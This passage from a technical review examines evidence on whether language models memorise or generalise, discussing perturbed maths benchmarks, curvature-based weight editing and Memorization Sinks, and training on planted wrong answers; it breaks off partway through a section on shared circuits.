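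Huang and colleagues address this difficulty by examining the errors on problems where a model failed the hard version but solved the original or the simple one. There were 56 such problems for o1-mini and 115 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They compare the wrong solutions with solutions to the easier versions, and attribute 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to memorisation.

These percentages come from reading only 20 errors. If that means 20 per model, they correspond to 8 errors for o1-mini and 5 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with 95% confidence intervals of 19% to 64% and 9% to 49%. The intervals overlap so much that the difference between the models could easily be chance. Taken at face value, the percentages imply about 22 memorisation errors for o1-mini and 29 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, or 8% and 10% of all 279 problems. On these figures, the stronger model makes about as many such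 errors as the weaker one, and they are a larger share of its errors because it makes fewer others.

The classification also depends on judgement. A solver who recalls the original problem and a solver who overlooks a new condition can write the same solution. A more objective measure is how often a wrong answer to the hard version equals the right answer to the original. This happened in 9 of o1-mini's 60 errors (15%) and 13 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 171 (8%). The measure misses cases where the old method gives a new wrong answer because the numbers have changed, and it includes some coincidences. With one exception among all the models, these responses were worded differently from the model's response to the original problem, so the models were not reciting a stored solution word for word.

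MATH's split into training and test problems allows another check. If memories of particular training problems misled the models, they should do worse on hard versions of training problems than on hard versions of test problems. Instead, 12 of the 18 models did better on the hard versions of training problems. This result is not conclusive, since the test problems are also public and the two sets may differ in difficulty, but it fits better with a method learned from many similar problems than with the memory of a single one.

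Huang and colleagues also tried placing the original problem and its solution in the prompt, before the hard version. They report that this can mislead models. o1-mini got 24 problems wrong that it had solved without the example, but it also solved 24 that it had got wrong, so its accuracy did not change. Because o1-mini's answers vary from run to run, some changes in both directions would occur even without the example. To measure the misleading effect, the researchers would have to compare these changes with those between two runs without the example.

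Giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet the original solution raised its accuracy on the hard versions from 38.7% to 49.5%, while giving it a random example from the same subject raised it only to 40.9%. The original method is often partly useful, even on a hard version. In the round-table problem, for example, the new answer is one third of the original answer.

### Familiar puzzles with a new principle

An older experiment deals better with the problem of difficulty. In *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Mathematics?*, Ma, Xie and colleagues (2024) altered puzzles based on the Cognitive Reflection Test, a psychological test of short problems that tempt people into a quick wrong answer. In one group, the number of people infected by a virus doubles every day and reaches the whole city after 6 days, so half the city was infected on day 5, which is the answer the puzzle asks for. In the altered puzzles,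 the number rises by a constant amount each day. If it started near zero, half the city would be infected after about 3 days.

Across five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3, average accuracy fell from 86.8% on the original growth puzzles to 12.5% on the altered ones. In 51.4% of the errors, the models repeated the original steps and answer. Human test-takers did better on the altered puzzles than on the originals, so the altered ones were probably not simply harder. In another group, the original puzzles require adding two distances, while the altered ones involve two routes that share a stretch, which should be counted only once. The models' accuracy fell from 99.1% to 1.5% on this group, and 95.9% of the errors came from adding the two distances as before. People also found these altered puzzles harder, but their accuracy fell by only 14%.

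Ma and colleagues then tested o1-preview, a reasoning model OpenAI had just released. Changing only the numbers in the puzzles did not significantly affect its accuracy. When the underlying principle changed, it solved 10.0% of the puzzles, and 82.5% of its wrong answers matched the answers to the original puzzles. This is the clearest example of a model that handles simple perturbations but fails when the old method no longer works.

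The human comparison is limited because only five people took part, all from the researchers' own laboratory, and each answered a fifth of the problems. The altered puzzles are also close to famous ones, so a model might treat the change as an error and answer the famous version instead. That would be a poor response to a clearly worded problem, but even a model that understood both kinds of growth could misjudge the writer's intention in this way.

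### Missing questions and irrelevant numbers

Another way to look for stored methods is to remove the question from a problem. In *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness*, Sun, Dai and colleagues (2025) deleted the last sentence, which usually states what to calculate, from each problem in GSM8K, a set of school word problems. The 13 models still gave the expected answer to between 20.2% and 36.6% of the problems. GPT-4o scored highest, at 36.6%, compared with its 96.3% on the complete problems.

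Sun and colleagues suggest that the models rely on memorised templates or pattern matching. They add that the models' reasoning in the successful cases was the same as for the complete problems. But a reader can often guess a missing question. One problem describes a man who buys a house for $80,000 and spends $50,000 on repairs, which increases its value by 150%. Most people would guess that the question is about his profit. Without a human comparison, or a set of newly written problems with their questions removed, we cannot say how much of the 20% to 37% requires memory of GSM8K. The o1-mini example above is more informative, because the model answered a different question from the one it was given.

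The same study contains better evidence of a method used too widely. Sun and colleagues inserted irrelevant sentences into the problems. One such sentence without numbers lowered the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small model specialised in mathematics, only from 94.1% to 94.0%, but one with numbers lowered it to 84.5%. A sentence with numbers lowered the commercial models' accuracy by about 2 percentage points. In one case, OpenAI's o3 also calculated results from the irrelevant facts.

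In most school word problems, every number matters, so using all of them is a sensible strategy, but it fails when a problem includes an irrelevant number. A model could have learned this strategy from thousands of different problems without memorising any one of them. Sun and colleagues also interpret these errors as a sign of reliance on memory, but "memorised item" is a poor description of such a general strategy.

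### Changed rules of arithmetic

In *MATH-Perturb*, people had to judge which errors came from an old method. *MATHEMAGIC* (O'Brien, Haddow and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by changing the rules of arithmetic, so that one kind of error can be identified from the answer alone. For example, if the plus sign means multiplication, 123 + 10 equals 1,230. A model that answers 133 has gone back to ordinary arithmetic, while any other wrong answer is a different kind of error. The paper uses nine such changes, including swapping two digits, reversing the digits of every number and adding a constant to each result.

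The models either read a description of the new rule or had to work it out from examples. The table shows their average accuracy in percent.

| Model | Rule described, no examples | 512 examples, no description | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 83.7 | 87.2 | 96.4 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 81.7 | 51.1 | 81.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 71.4 | 47.2 | 76.9 |

With neither a description nor examples, GPT-5 scored 19.8%, because ordinary arithmetic gives the right answer to about a fifth of the questions. When Qwen2.5 72B had only examples, it went back to ordinary arithmetic less often as the number of examples increased, and made more new kinds of error instead. For swapped and reversed digits, it still often used ordinary arithmetic after 512 examples.

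A model that goes back to ordinary arithmetic when the rule is not described may only have failed to find the rule and used the most plausible default. Questions that describe the rule are a better test of whether a model can set aside a familiar method. GPT-5 answered 16.3% of these wrongly without examples and 3.6% with them, so the familiar method could have misled it on at most those percentages of questions.

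O'Brien and colleagues describe ordinary arithmetic as memorised knowledge that gets in the way of reasoning. A model may well recall that 15 + 4 is 19, but models can also apply arithmetic as a general skill to sums absent from their training data. When a model uses a familiar method in the wrong place, the error therefore does not show whether it has memorised particular cases or learned something general.

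Additional training in mathematics may make the problem worse. With 64 examples and no description, the general version of Qwen2.5 7B scored 34.7%, while the mathematics version scored 20.4%, close to the score that ordinary arithmetic would give. The mathematics version probably kept applying the usual rules, although its accuracy alone does not prove this.

### Methods that fit but do not transfer

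A memorised method should at least work on other problems that call for it. Hao, Zhai and Wan (2025), in *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning*, tested this with all 1,051 problems set between 1938 and 2024 in the Putnam, an American university competition. They made four versions of each problem by renaming its variables, and a fifth, the kernel rewrite, by changing the mathematical setting and the answer while keeping the plan of the proof. Because the original plan still works, a kernel rewrite is a simple perturbation as defined here, although it may still be hard. A model that fails on one has failed to use a method that fits, which is a different error from applying a method where it does not fit.

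Kernel rewrites lowered accuracy much more than new variable names did. On the kernel rewrites, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 78.4% to 63.5%, and o3 from 51.5% to 38.6%. With new variable names, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored at least 72.8% and o3 at least 46.8%. Across 18 models, kernel rewrites lowered accuracy by an average of about 10 percentage points.

Some of this loss reflects added difficulty. In one rewritten problem about the best shape for a buoy, the plan stays the same, but the last step changes from a simple expression to a cubic equation. Hao and colleagues had a language model compare the difficulty of each pair without being told which version was the original. It rated 487 of the rewrites as harder, 27 as easier and 537 as equally difficult. Among the equally difficult pairs, average accuracy fell only from 21.5% to 18.1%. The largest average loss from new names on the same problems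 was 2.0 percentage points.

*MATH-Perturb* has no similar correction for difficulty, and Hao and colleagues criticise its hard versions for mixing the effect of difficulty with the effect of the change itself. If much of the loss on the Putnam problems disappears when difficulty is held roughly constant, much of the loss on the hard versions might too.

Four models also received the beginning of an expert solution to problems they had solved in the original version but failed in a new one. This helped significantly when only the names had changed, but not with the kernel rewrites. The excerpt stopped at the first equation, so it may have been too short to convey the plan.

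Hao and colleagues also report the most recent results, from a test of DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) on a sample of 100 Putnam problems. On the 76 problems with usable answers to both the original and the rewrite, its accuracy fell from 56.6% to 32.9%. It failed the rewrites of 24 problems it had solved, and solved the rewrites of 6 it had failed. A smaller model from the same family, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, lost an average of 22.6 percentage points over three runs. These losses are larger than those of o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so there is no sign that the gap has narrowed. But the sample is small and is not corrected for difficulty, and the older models were tested on the full set of problems.

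The evidence on methods that no longer fit is older. In *MATH-Perturb*, stronger models kept more of their accuracy. The hard-version score was 83% of the original score for o1-mini and 60% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Huang and colleagues have since added models from early 2025, such as DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to the project's website. Scores for the leading models of 2026 do not seem to be available, so it is unknown whether the gap between the two scores has narrowed further. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* found that most leading models cope well with altered text, but this does not answer the question because the benchmark changes only how a problem is written, not the method needed to solve it.

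### Memorised method or over-applied skill

People also use familiar methods where they do not fit. Psychologists call this the Einstellung effect, which *Large Language Models are Fixated by Red Herrings* (2023) defines as the negative effect of previous experience on solving new problems. The classic demonstration uses puzzles about measuring water with three jars, A, B and C. After several puzzles solved by filling B, then pouring off A once and C twice, many people keep using this method when a shorter one would do, or get stuck when it fails. If the jars hold 28, 76 and 3 litres and the target is 25, the practised method gives 76 − 28 − 3 − 3 = 42, while the shorter 28 − 3 gives 25.

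These people have found a valid method and stopped checking whether it applies. They can still subtract, and they have not merely memorised earlier puzzles. On this reading, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's error on the round-table problem is a lapse in an otherwise general skill. The model solved the same problem in half of its attempts, which required real knowledge of counting. Models also revert to ordinary arithmetic and use irrelevant numbers, and no particular training problem could explain these errors. The lack of a consistent disadvantage on hard versions of MATH's training problems also supports this reading.

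The case for memorisation is strongest for the altered puzzles. o1-preview coped with new numbers but mostly gave the original answer when the principle changed, even though people found two of the three groups of altered puzzles easier than the originals. A model with a general skill at growth problems should be able to tell doubling from adding a constant amount. If a model misses that difference mainly when the wording resembles a famous puzzle, the wording is probably triggering a stored solution. Huang and colleagues similarly describe the blind use of learned techniques as a new form of memorisation.

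The human parallel doesn't rule out memory either. According to *Large Language Models are Fixated by Red Herrings*, research has found that misleading clues hinder people more when they remember the clues more strongly. If the same is true of models, they should misapply a method more often when the problem that goes with it is more common in their training data. *Is your LLM trapped in a Mental Set?* (2025) looks for the effect in models more directly but is less helpful. It treats the number of steps that Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o need for mathematics problems as a sign of fixation. But a long solution can be correct and appropriate, so the number of steps does not show that a model has used the wrong method.

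Both explanations assume that the model applies a method to problems the method cannot solve. They differ on which training data causes the error. In the broad sense of memorisation used here, the error is due to memorisation if it would disappear after retraining the model without the original problem and its near copies, but with the other problems on the same topic. If the error persisted, the model would have learned the method from the topic as a whole and applied it too widely.

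Retraining a large model for this purpose is rarely practical, but rewording the problem is easy. A tester could keep the mathematics of the ordered round-table problem but describe it in terms unlike the original, for instance as three consecutive stops on a circular bus route. If the model then stopped answering 1/12, the familiar wording would be the likely cause. If it still overlooked the order just as often, a weakness in its general method would be the better explanation.

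## Separating memorised content in a model's weights

Researchers can alter an existing model's weights instead of retraining it without a particular item. If memorised text and general skills rely on different weights, deleting those used for memorised text should stop the model reciting it and leave the skills intact. Researchers could then separate memorisation from generalisation by mechanism, even where they cannot distinguish the two by changing the model's input.

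### Searching for the responsible weights

Most attempts start with a list of memorised texts and look for the weights the model needs to recite them. In 2023, Maini and colleagues proposed a greedy search that uses gradients to find these weights and deletes them step by step. Sakarvadia, Ajith and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Memorization in Language Models*, compared this search with 16 other ways of reducing memorisation. They planted two kinds of artificial sequence in the training data of small models. "Noise" sequences contained random errors, and "backdoor" sequences contained a trigger that was always followed by the same repeated token.

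The paper's own best method, BalancedSubnet, trains a mask, a yes-or-no decision for each weight about whether to delete it. Training favours deleting weights necessary for the memorised sequences and penalises deleting those also necessary for other text. In a four-layer model trained on number sequences, BalancedSubnet cut the share of noisy sequences the model reproduced from 34.73% to 0.06%, while accuracy on new sequences fell only from 96.98% to 96.11%. The greedy search left 5.98% of the noisy sequences and nearly all the backdoors in place.

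These results show that researchers can delete particular memorised sequences with little harm to the model. But the planted sequences were unlike the rest of the data, which probably made them easier to isolate. Also, a method that needs a list of targets does not show whether memorised texts have anything in common inside the model.

Chen and colleagues looked for parts of the model that help reproduce every kind of memorised text. They disabled attention heads, the components that let a transformer draw on earlier tokens, one at a time and checked how much of each memorised sequence the model still produced. In OLMo3 32B, about 1.4% of the heads ranked in the top fifth by importance for every kind of text, and in Pythia 12B none did. The layers that held the important heads also differed between model families. In the last few layers, the probability of the next token rose sharply for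 both memorised and unmemorised text, so the final steps of producing text do not seem specific to memorisation.

### Curvature for one item and for many

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, took a different approach and looked for a property that memorised texts share wherever the model stores them. They work at Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models. The property is loss curvature, which measures how fast the model's error grows when its weights move in a given direction. If the error is at its lowest point along that direction, a small step of size ε raises it by about

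½ × curvature × ε²

A step of 0.1 therefore adds 0.25 to the loss if the curvature is 50, and 0.025 if it is 5.

Earlier studies found high loss curvature in some directions for a single memorised item. The model relies on finely tuned weights to reproduce the item, so a small change to them stops it from doing so. *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) reports a similar link in image generators. When memorisation began, images that a model copied had higher curvature than those it did not, but curvature could not predict how often the model would copy a particular image.

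Averaging over many items reverses this pattern. Suppose a model has memorised 100 items, and each has a curvature of 50 in its own direction and zero in the other 99 items' directions. Averaged over all the items, the curvature in each of these directions is 50/100 = 0.5. Suppose every item also uses one shared direction, perhaps because it helps with grammar. If the curvature there is only 5 for each item, the average is also 5, ten times as high. Goodfire's *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature* explains that a direction that is flat on average affects the loss on very few texts.

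### Ranking and deleting parts of a weight matrix

Calculating the curvature exactly would require a number for every pair of weights, and the model has billions of weights. Merullo and colleagues use an approximation called K-FAC, which handles one weight matrix W at a time:

1. Run about 20 million tokens of text through the model. At each token, record the activations a that enter the matrix and the gradients g at its output, which measure how the loss would respond to a change in each output value.
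2. Average the products of these values to get two covariance matrices, A = average of aaᵀ and G = average of ggᵀ.
3. Find the eigenvectors of both. An eigenvector vⱼ of A is a pattern in the matrix's input, and its eigenvalue μⱼ measures how strongly the pattern occurs. An eigenvector uᵢ of G is a pattern in the output, and its eigenvalue λᵢ measures how strongly the loss depends on it.
4. Pair every output pattern with every input pattern. Each pair is a direction in which the matrix can change, and its average curvature is approximately λᵢ × μⱼ.
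5. Express W as a weighted sum of these pairs, with coefficients Cᵢⱼ = uᵢᵀWvⱼ. Keep the pairs with the highest products until they account for a chosen share of the total, and set all other coefficients to zero.

For example, if the eigenvalues are 8 and 2 for G and 5 and 1 for A, the four products are 40, 10, 8 and 2, which add up to 60. Keeping 60% of the curvature requires a total of at least 36, so the procedure keeps the first pair and deletes the other three. A few components can therefore account for most of the curvature.

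The procedure ranks the components without a list of memorised texts, but Merullo and colleagues used such a list to decide which layers to edit and how much to delete. For OLMo-2 7B, they edited two of the three feed-forward matrices in each of layers 23, 24 and 25, and kept 60% of the curvature.

### Effects on recitation

To find memorised passages, the researchers gave OLMo-2 7B the first 64 tokens of passages from its training data and checked whether it predicted the next 48 exactly. They collected 1,000 memorised passages, tuned the methods on half of them and tested the methods on the other half. A second test set contained 512 famous historical quotations that the model could finish word for word.

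Before any editing, memorised text activated the bottom half of the ranked components 23.1% more strongly on average than other text did at the input of layer 22's feed-forward block, while other text activated the top tenth 26% more strongly. So the ranking reflects memorisation, but only by degree, since both kinds of text activate components at both ends.

The table compares the model's recitation after three kinds of deletion. Perplexity measures how uncertain the model is about ordinary text, and lower is better.

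| Version of OLMo-2 7B | Training passages recited | Quotations recited | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.04 |
| BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.59 |
| Lowest-curvature components deleted | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.84 |
| Smallest singular values deleted | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.49 |

BalancedSubnet and the curvature edit did about equally well on the training passages, but the curvature edit was far more effective on the quotations, which neither method had used. This supports the claim that memorised texts share a recognisable signature, because the edit removed texts it had not been given. Perplexity rose by 20% with the curvature edit and by 24% with BalancedSubnet. However, BalancedSubnet kept the model's most likely next tokens closer to the original model's, scoring 0.97 out of 1 against 0.91 for the curvature edit.

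The last row of the table weakens the case for curvature as the explanation. Singular values measure how strongly a matrix acts along different directions, and calculating them requires only the weights, without any text or loss. Yet deleting the smallest ones worked nearly as well as the curvature edit in this model. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the two rankings overlap because the weights respond most to the most common input patterns, but did not test this directly. In the 1-billion-weight version of OLMo-2, the curvature edit worked better on the quotations, leaving 27.7% of them compared with 39.6% for the singular-value edit.

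The clearest separation came from image classifiers. Merullo and colleagues trained these on a standard photo dataset in which 10% of the images had random labels. No general rule predicts a random label, so a model can learn it only by memorising the image. After they deleted the low-curvature components, the model reproduced 3.5% of the random labels, down from 81.6%. It gave the correct label for 66.5% of the same images, up from 10.5%, and its accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%. The weights must already have held the general ability to recognise these images, with the memorised labels overriding it.

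The researchers do not claim that their edit permanently erases memorised text. In the edited language model, changing the position of the text in the prompt raised the average exact match from 6.6 to 13.3 tokens. They also expect that further training could bring some of the text back. No independent replication of the language-model results seems to have appeared by October 2026.

### Effects on facts, arithmetic and reasoning

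Merullo and colleagues then ran the edited model on a wide range of tasks. Logical reasoning kept 95% to 106% of its original score, and questions with a source text in the prompt kept 93% to 99%. Questions that the model had to answer from its own knowledge kept 74% to 86%, and mathematics 66% to 74%. Recitation kept 3% to 16%. Individual scores, in percent, show the contrast:

| Task | Original | Curvature edit | BalancedSubnet |
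|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions, no source | 78.0 | 64.8 | 76.6 |
| Trivia questions, with a source | 76.0 | 72.0 | 70.8 |
| School word problems (GSM8K) | 67.5 | 44.7 | 61.0 |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 29.2 | 11.6 | 27.2 |
| Counting objects | 62.4 | 39.6 | 45.6 |
| True-or-false logic expressions | 76.4 | 81.2 | 75.6 |
| Putting three objects in order from clues | 56.4 | 60.8 | 56.8 |

One word problem from GSM8K shows how specific the damage can be. Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. The edited model wrote the same steps as the original and correctly found 80 and 160, but then gave 20 + 80 + 160 as 220 instead of 260. Problems with several calculations allow more chances for such errors, which exaggerates the drop on GSM8K. But the edited model also did much worse on single additions and subtractions of two-digit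 numbers.

The small gains in logic are less certain than the losses in arithmetic. The improvement on the true-or-false expressions is 12 questions out of 250, which could be chance. Guessing probably doesn't explain why scores on the reasoning tests held steady, although many of the tests are multiple choice, which limits how far scores can fall. On one set of yes/no questions about a passage, the edited model kept 99% of its raw score and 98% of its above-chance performance.

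Merullo and colleagues infer that model behaviour lies on a continuum from recitation to reasoning, with facts and arithmetic in between. The activations are consistent with this. In the edited layers, memorised text activated the bottom of the ranking about 1.6 times as strongly as one set of science questions did, while arithmetic activated it more strongly than ordinary text did. Gan and colleagues describe a similar ordering in research that traces model outputs back to the training data, where factual questions depended most on memorisation, while translation and reasoning tended to produce more novel output.

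However, the BalancedSubnet column shows that this method removed nearly as many of the training passages as the curvature edit did, while the model kept 98% of its score on trivia without a source and 90% of its GSM8K arithmetic score. If arithmetic and recitation depended on the same weights, removing the passages should have damaged arithmetic more. The results are easier to explain if the two use different weights that happen to have similarly low average curvature.

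### What the deletion removes

The edit deletes components that few texts use, and these aren't necessarily the ones that hold memorised content. The next table extends the earlier invented example to four directions, again averaged over 100 texts.

| Direction supports | Texts that use it | Curvature for each of them | Average curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
| One memorised passage | 1 | 50 | 0.5 |
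| Grammar | 100 | 5 | 5 |
| A general method of addition | 2 | 20 | 0.4 |
| A licence template | 20 | 50 | 10 |

If the edit deletes every direction with an average below 1, it removes the passage and keeps the grammar, as intended. But because few texts contain sums, it also removes the method of addition, even though that method works for any numbers. And it keeps the licence template, which the model has memorised, because many texts share the wording.

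The addition row may describe a real case. Merullo and colleagues say that arithmetic could suffer either because the model memorised the sums or because exact calculation needs narrowly used directions, but their results do not show which. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, published in 2026, describes a general-purpose addition module in another model, Llama 3.1 8B, which represents numbers as positions on a circle. If OLMo-2 has something similar, the edit may have damaged a general mechanism rather than a collection of remembered sums.

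Two experiments could help to decide whether arithmetic declined after the edit because the model had memorised sums. The first would compare the unedited model's accuracy on sums that are common in its training data with its accuracy on rare ones. There are only 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers, so a model could have memorised many of their sums, and if it had, it should be much better at the common ones. The second would estimate the curvature on text full of calculations, so that directions used for addition would rank higher. If arithmetic survived the new edit, it would have declined earlier because sums are rare in ordinary text.

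The results on facts also suggest that the edit tracks how widely a component is used. Merullo and colleagues sorted 26 kinds of fact roughly by how common they are in training data. Common kinds, such as the largest city of a country, hardly changed. The accuracy for the rarest, such as the chief executive of a company, fell by 78%. Like the fact about Paris, both kinds count as memorised in the broad sense used here. (The ordering came from an older OLMo model trained on different data, so it is only approximate.)

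The researchers removed near-identical passages, including templated code and comments, from their test set. This kept a few common templates from dominating the results, but it also means that we can learn little about templates from the 3.4% in the table. In one randomly chosen example, the prompt came from a list of web-page tags, each with a sample text such as "This is heading 4". The original model continued to heading 6 and then gave the text for the next tag, which makes letters italic. The edited model also reached heading 6 and moved on to the italic tag, but wrote "This is heading 7" as its text. It had lost the exact passage but still followed the pattern of adding one, even where the pattern no longer applied. This single example is weak evidence, especially since the model could have picked up the pattern from the prompt.

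*CrispEdit* (2026) edits a model's knowledge only along the same flat, low-curvature directions, to avoid damaging its other abilities. *CurvDelta* (2026) does the same for both learning and unlearning. If adding content along these directions is safe because little else depends on them, their defining feature is again narrow use.

A clean deletion doesn't prove that a model had memorised the deleted content, either. Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *AI Engram*, isolate the part of a weight matrix that serves a chosen concept with the formula

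W⁺ = W Σ⁺ (Σ⁺ + Σ⁻)†

where Σ⁺ and Σ⁻ summarise the activations for the concept and for everything else, and † stands for a generalised form of division. If a pattern in the input has a strength of 9 for pictures of cats and 1 for all other pictures, the formula assigns 90% of the corresponding weights to cats. Subtracting this part from an image classifier removed its ability to recognise cats and left the other nine categories largely intact. But recognising new pictures of cats is generalisation. The method separates one topic from another, and a topic can include both memorised items and general skills.

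### Natural text and odd text

The image classifiers memorised random labels, and Sakarvadia and colleagues' models memorised planted errors. Ordinary passages may be harder to separate, because a model can use its knowledge of the language to store them. In *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) tested this by training a model on 20,000 children's stories. In one version of the data, they repeated 100 ordinary stories 128 times. In the other, they added random tokens to the repeated stories, so that the memorised content was unlike normal text.

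Ghosal and colleagues then tried to remove the memorised sequences with two existing methods that look for the responsible neurons. One method removed the random tokens effectively and did little damage to the model, but it was less effective on the ordinary stories and did more damage. They also prove that, in a simplified linear network, training does not settle on a solution that stores memorised text separately from general features. Success with random labels is therefore weak evidence that memorised prose, let alone a template, can be separated from general knowledge of the language.

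The ordinary stories also gave no sign of separate phases of learning, since the model's loss on repeated and unseen stories fell at the same time. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, found something similar in Pythia models trained on real text. By step 10,000 of training, Pythia 1B could predict more than 80% of the tokens in the sequences it would end up memorising. Its score on a basic grammar test first levelled off around the same time. The researchers place their finding alongside other work, including a 2024 study by Dankers and Titov, that contrasts memorisation with generalisation and finds the two entangled.

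Eichin and colleagues explain the process by splitting the effect of each training update on a sequence into three factors:

change in loss = −(sensitivity of the sequence) × (size of the update) × (alignment)

Alignment is 1 if the update moves the weights in the direction that most improves the model's prediction of the sequence, 0 if it has no effect on that prediction, and −1 if it moves them the opposite way. Training on a sequence itself gave an alignment of 0.3 to 0.4 for memorised sequences with many copies, about 0.25 for memorised sequences with few copies, and about 0.18 for sequences that the model never memorised. Updates from other text tended to undo the learning of the sequences with many copies, which would explain why these need so much repetition. The same updates had almost no effect on average on memorised sequences with few copies. So some memorised sequences seem to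 occupy directions that little else uses, as the curvature account assumes, while others compete with the rest of the training data.

Memorisation involved the lower layers most, and deleting a small set of influential weights stopped the final model from reproducing the sequences. The study covered only 32 sequences in each of four groups. It excluded code and repeating sequences because they contain so much boilerplate. Like the test set of Merullo and colleagues, it therefore provides little evidence about templates.

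### Keeping memorised text apart during training

Since ordinary passages are hard to remove after training, researchers have tried to make models store them separately from the start. The simplest design reserves some neurons for repeated texts and the rest for other texts. Ghosal and colleagues found that a model built this way learned the language less well, because most of its neurons never learned from the repeated texts. Deleting the reserved neurons also harmed its performance on new text, because the other neurons had been trained alongside them and had come to depend on them.

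Memorization Sinks, their alternative, trains a shared group of neurons on every text. This group made up 70% of the neurons in the main experiments. The other 30% form a pool, and each document's identity determines which pool neurons are active when the model trains on it. After training, the researchers delete the whole pool. The design relies on general patterns building up in the shared neurons, where many documents reinforce them. Other documents overwrite the details of a single passage in the shared neurons before the passage is repeated, but those details survive in the pool because its neurons are active less often.

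An earlier design, example-tied dropout by Maini and colleagues, gave each training example its own small set of weights. When Sakarvadia and colleagues tried it on number sequences, the model memorised none of the noise but was only 41.60% accurate, compared with 96.98% for ordinary training. Memorization Sinks, by contrast, matched ordinary training on unseen text when trained on children's stories. After the deletion, its loss on the repeated stories was about 66% of that of a model that had not memorised them. In larger tests on models with 360 million and 1.7 billion weights, deleting the pool closed at least half of the gap in loss between repeated and unseen stories.

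These results show that training can make memorised and general content more separable than in ordinary models. The separation was partial, since much of the gap in loss remained after the deletion. Ghosal and colleagues also caution that they worked on a small scale and did not test whether determined attackers could still extract the text.

The design also requires someone to decide which documents count as the same. It tolerated errors in up to 10% of the document labels, but separated the content much less well when half were wrong. Licence notices are hard to label. If every notice has its own label, thousands of documents reinforce the same legal wording in the shared neurons, and the wording remains after the deletion as if it were general knowledge. If all the notices share one label, the wording should end up in the pool, and the deletion would also remove the model's ability to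 complete a notice for a new owner.

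## Memorised answers that rely on general mechanisms

Deleting a memorised item from a model's weights is safe only if the model does not need those weights for anything else. Memorization Sinks tries to keep memorised items in separate weights during training, but ordinary training may store them in weights that the model also uses for other tasks. In several experiments, models used their general abilities to produce memorised answers, even when those answers were wrong.

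### Planted errors in two simple tasks

Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *Reason to Rote*, trained small transformers from scratch on data with label noise, meaning wrong answers that a model can fit only by memorising them. One task was to add two numbers between 1000 and 4999. Of the 40,000 sums in the training data, 5% had a wrong answer. For example, 3012 + 2473 is 5485, but the training data gave 7143. Every digit of a wrong answer differed from the corresponding digit of the true sum, so adding correctly could not produce any part of it. The researchers measured generalisation on another 10,000 sums with correct answers.

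The other task used questions about invented people, such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?" In the training data, Drew is Adam's mentor and has a crush on Helen. A model can therefore answer a question it wasn't trained on by finding the intermediate person, Drew, and then Drew's crush. Again, 5% of the 6,400 training questions had a wrong answer.

By the end of training, the models reproduced nearly all the planted errors and answered nearly all the unseen items correctly, so the researchers could compare memorisation and generalisation inside a single model.

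When Du and colleagues added the correct first digit to the prompt for a memorised sum, so that it ended in "=5" instead of "=", the addition model almost always completed the correct answer instead of giving the memorised one, although the training data never contained the correct answer to that sum. The first digit largely determines which answer the model gives, and most of the other results for addition concern only that digit.

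### The order of learning

Du and colleagues tracked the answers to the noisy items over 12,000 training steps, or about 600 passes over the data. The addition model first learned to give the true sums, and by step 4,000 it did so for nearly 100% of the noisy items, even though the training data contradicted all of these answers. Elsewhere the paper reports the near-perfect score at step 1,000, so the exact timing is unclear. After about step 5,000, the model gave fewer true sums and more of the planted errors. On the two-step questions, the true answers also came before the planted errors, though the model never reached 100% on the true answers.

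Other models learn in a different order, and Du and colleagues do not claim that generalisation always comes first. *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) describes small networks whose accuracy on unseen items rose from chance to perfect well after they had overfitted their training data. Liu and Lu (2026) found in *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* that two-layer networks fitted wrong answers slightly earlier than right ones. They suggest that training on the whole dataset at every step gives each wrong answer more influence on the weights. In the Pythia models that Eichin and colleagues studied, the two abilities developed at about the same time.

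### The true answer inside the model

A model that has memorised 7143 might retrieve the stored answer without doing the addition, or it might add the numbers and then override the result. To find out, Du and colleagues used the logit lens, which converts the model's internal state after an early layer into a prediction, as if that layer were the last. At layer 2 of the four-layer model, this gave the true first digit for about 50% of the memorised sums and the planted digit for about 10%. One layer later, the figures were about 0% and 100%.

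Always guessing the most common first digit would be right about 22% of the time, so the 50% reflects some calculation. But the model may not have calculated the whole sum. The first digit of the sum is either the total of the two thousands digits or one more, depending on whether the lower digits carry. The two cases are about equally common, so a model that had only added 3 and 2 by layer 2 would also score about 50%.

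For the two-step questions, the researchers trained a probe like Slonski's on the model's internal state. At layer 5, it found the true answer to more than 30% of the memorised questions, compared with 5% for guessing among the 20 possible people. They also trained a larger model, Qwen2.5 with 500 million weights, from scratch on the noisy sums. It showed the same shift from the true answer in early layers to the planted one in later layers.

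These results support the idea that the model overrides a true answer. But a probe or a logit lens shows only that information is present, so the model might routinely compute the true answer and retrieve the memorised one independently.

### Whether the memory uses the calculation

Du and colleagues therefore looked for mechanisms that the abilities share. For each ability, they extracted a circuit, a subset of the model's components and connections that is enough to reproduce that ability. They estimated each connection's importance from the effect of replacing its value with its value on another prompt. They then kept just enough of the most important connections to recover a chosen share of the model's normal output, such as 99%.

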